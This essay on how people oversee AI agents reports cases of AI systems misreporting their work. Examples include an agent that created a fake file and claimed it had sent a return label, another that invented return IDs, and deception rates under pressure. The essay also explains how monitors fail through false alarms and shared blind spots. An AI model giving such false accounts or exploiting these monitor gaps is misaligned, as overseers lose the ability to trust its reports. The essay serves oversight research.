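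Overseers often have to check a whole series of actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this with employees of a large technology company and an AI that browses the web. In the first study, 12 people used it for tasks such as ordering a pizza and working out whether an aquarium pass was worth buying. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. One person believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

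The researchers then designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the AI's assumptions and linked each to the relevant screenshot. Twelve other people each judged four finished tasks with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. People judged correctly 72.9% of the time with the old display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

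The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display's small gain came entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. The new display marked requirements as complete based on the AI's own account, so an error in that account could put a reassuring tick next to an unmet requirement. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 people, but they give no sign that a tidier summary helps people find more errors.

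### Checking a report against the record

The people in both studies were looking for mistakes, which an AI can make while honestly reporting what it did. Zhang and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an AI's report was dishonest. A user asked for a label for returning a cabinet, but the file was unreadable. One AI told the user so. Another created a text file with the original file's name, emailed it to the user's friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. The dishonest AI got the higher score for completing the task, so an overseer who saw only that score would have preferred it.

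Here the overseer has an advantage over almost everyone else who judges honesty. The system's record shows which file it opened and what it sent, so the overseer can compare the report with what happened. Call-centre agents and border guards have no such record of what a customer feels or a traveller intends. Unlike a border guard judging a traveller, the overseer can also run the AI again on the same request, or remove the message that seemed to prompt the false report and see whether the behaviour changes.

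An overseer can't be sure from the record what the AI intended. Zhang and colleagues avoid this question by counting a report as deceptive if it misleads the user about something important that the system had already encountered, whatever the reason. That definition is enough for an overseer deciding whether to trust a refund report, but perhaps not for someone deciding whether a system would mislead users on purpose when more was at stake.

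A monitor's suspicion score could help most if it came with a pointer to the record the overseer should open. If the screen showed "the payment system returned an error, but the report lists the refund as sent", the overseer could confirm it in seconds. An overseer who sees only a score of 80 doesn't know where to start and may guess.

### When misconduct is rare

Zhang and colleagues put nine AI systems under pressure, for example with a message from someone in authority that conflicted with the user's request. The share of runs judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5, across 472 runs, to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt the systems, so everyday rates are probably lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that AI systems severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

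At that rate, false alarms could easily outnumber real cases. Take 1,000 sessions, of which 20 contain a false report, and the probe that caught 57% of them. It would find about 11. Its 2% false-alarm rate applies to each turn, however, and an honest session of 16 turns offers 16 chances for a false alarm. If those chances were independent, 28% of honest sessions would contain at least one:

1 − 0.98¹⁶ = 0.28

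The overseer would then get about 271 false alarms, and only 4% of the flagged sessions would contain a false report. Turns in the same session probably resemble each other, which would concentrate the false alarms in fewer sessions. In the most favourable case, they would all fall in 2% of the honest sessions, and about 37% of the flagged sessions would contain a false report. Anyone buying a monitor should ask whether its false-alarm rate is per message, per turn or per session.

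If each flag took ten minutes to check, the 282 flags in the worse case would take 47 hours, or about four hours for every false report found. That might be worthwhile if a false report could hide a serious security problem, but it would be hard to justify for small refunds. An overseer who has dismissed 20 false alarms in a row also has good reason to expect another, and may stop opening the record.

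People who oversee AI systems may face different pressures than people who judge other people. An AI assistant has no money to lose and won't be visibly hurt by an accusation, so overseers may be more willing to act on a flag. But stopping the assistant delays customers, which a manager who has promised faster refunds may not welcome. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger, so the low accusation rates in the lie-detection studies are a poor guide to how often overseers would stop an AI.

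Some of the pressure comes from convenience. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants mostly wanted to leave the AI running while they did something else, and then had to reconstruct what had happened. One admitted they "can shut [their] brain off when using these systems". Several said they would check everyday tasks less carefully than they had checked the AI's work in the study.

### Monitors that share the AI's mistakes

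A monitor may be built on the same kind of model as the assistant and may have only the assistant's account to work from. If a payment page misleads the assistant into thinking a refund went through, a monitor that sees the same page may make the same mistake. The overseer then becomes more confident because the two systems agree, even though their agreement adds almost no information.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined where AI systems go wrong in long tasks. In 72% of failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. None of the AI systems involved acted on that evidence in 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs. The paper cites earlier work which found that a checker with the same information as the worker adds little. Independent judges and fresh checks of the outside world, such as opening the customer's account to see whether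 the money arrived, could have caught more of the errors.

AI judges don't always favour similar models. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as their judge, and it gave the two highest deception rates to Gemini models, including itself. This result is evidence against simple favouritism, but it doesn't show how much deception the judge missed. To test for shared blind spots, a company could plant known errors in the record and count how often the assistant and the monitor miss the same ones.

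A human overseer can add an independent view only if the monitor hasn't already shaped that view. In an earlier experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted wrong answers often gave as their reason that the AI had followed a reasonable process. A monitor's summary could easily give the same impression, because a sensible plan can hide a step that went wrong.

### What an AI's wording signals

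People use wording as evidence about each other, with mixed success. We tend to take specific details as a sign that something happened, and a phrase like "wait, I've just realised" as a sign of fresh thought. An AI can produce both without the experience that normally prompts them. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, GLM 5.3 FlashX reported that returns had succeeded and gave an identification number for each, although the record showed only errors. A human liar might hesitate to invent numbers that someone could look up.

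Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can follow how a model uses its written reasoning. They took the reasoning of two models on simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it had depended on the deleted one. Then 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions about which of four earlier sentences a later one depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

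One example shows why this was so hard. The model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which sounds like filler. Most readers would probably trace the statement to the earlier sentence that gave the distance, but deleting that sentence made no difference.

The result may exaggerate how badly people misunderstand the reasoning. Without the filler, the model started its next sentence differently ("So first, maybe I should find …"), but it might still have used the same distance and reached the same answer. People who fail this test might also still recognise a plain statement that the AI plans to mislead a user. The study is stronger evidence against trusting an explanation of why an AI did something than against checking its reasoning for obvious warning signs.

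The same caution probably applies to emotional wording. A colleague's apology suggests that they know what went wrong and would be embarrassed to repeat it, but an AI assistant may apologise because it was trained to be polite, so its apology is weak evidence that its next report will be accurate. Software that labelled the apology "remorseful" would add a second questionable inference, because developers trained it on people's expressions, not an AI's.

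### Could AI readings of people weaken oversight of AI?

An overseer who has spent months accepting emotion labels might be quicker to accept a monitor's score. None of the experiments described so far tests this hypothesis, but several findings make it plausible. People absorbed a network's bias about sad faces, judges kept some of an AI's confidence after the AI was removed, and colonoscopists may have searched less carefully on days without software. But each of those effects appeared within one kind of task, and the overseer's habit would have to carry over from customers' voices to a computer's records.

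Hearing irritation in a voice is little help in checking a refund log, so losing that ability shouldn't matter much. A general habit of accepting what a screen shows seems more likely to carry over. An agent who has seen many wrong labels may instead have learned to distrust machine verdicts of every kind.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to four groups for several weeks of practice. Three groups would listen to recorded calls and judge the feelings of customers who had reported how they felt. One would see an AI's emotion label before answering, another would answer before seeing the label, and the third would have no AI. The fourth group would use AI for a task unrelated to people, such as spotting damaged parcels in photographs. If only the groups with emotion labels became worse overseers, using AI to read people would be the likely cause.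 If the parcel group also became worse, the problem would be reliance on AI in general.

Before and after the practice, everyone would check 40 reports by an AI assistant, ten of them false. They could open the full record for each report, and for half of them they would also see a monitor's assessment, which would sometimes be wrong. The researchers would measure how many false reports people caught, how many true ones they flagged, how confident they were and how often they opened the record before deciding. The last measure matters most because it would show a habit of not checking even when the monitor was right. A repeat test a month later would show whether any change lasted.

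The study would need to be fairly large. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group, if the study is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is:

People per group = 16 × (spread between people ÷ smallest effect worth detecting)²

If the change in people's catch rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting a five-point effect would take about 256 people per group, or 1,024 in all. Detecting a ten-point effect would take 64 per group.

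A quarter of the reports would be false, compared with 2% in the coding sessions, and people who see that many false reports are likely to stay more alert than they would at work. But at the realistic rate of 2%, 500 reports would contain only ten false ones, and few volunteers would read them all carefully. A company could avoid this problem by planting an occasional false report in its overseers' normal work, provided it told them beforehand and removed the report before it affected any customer.
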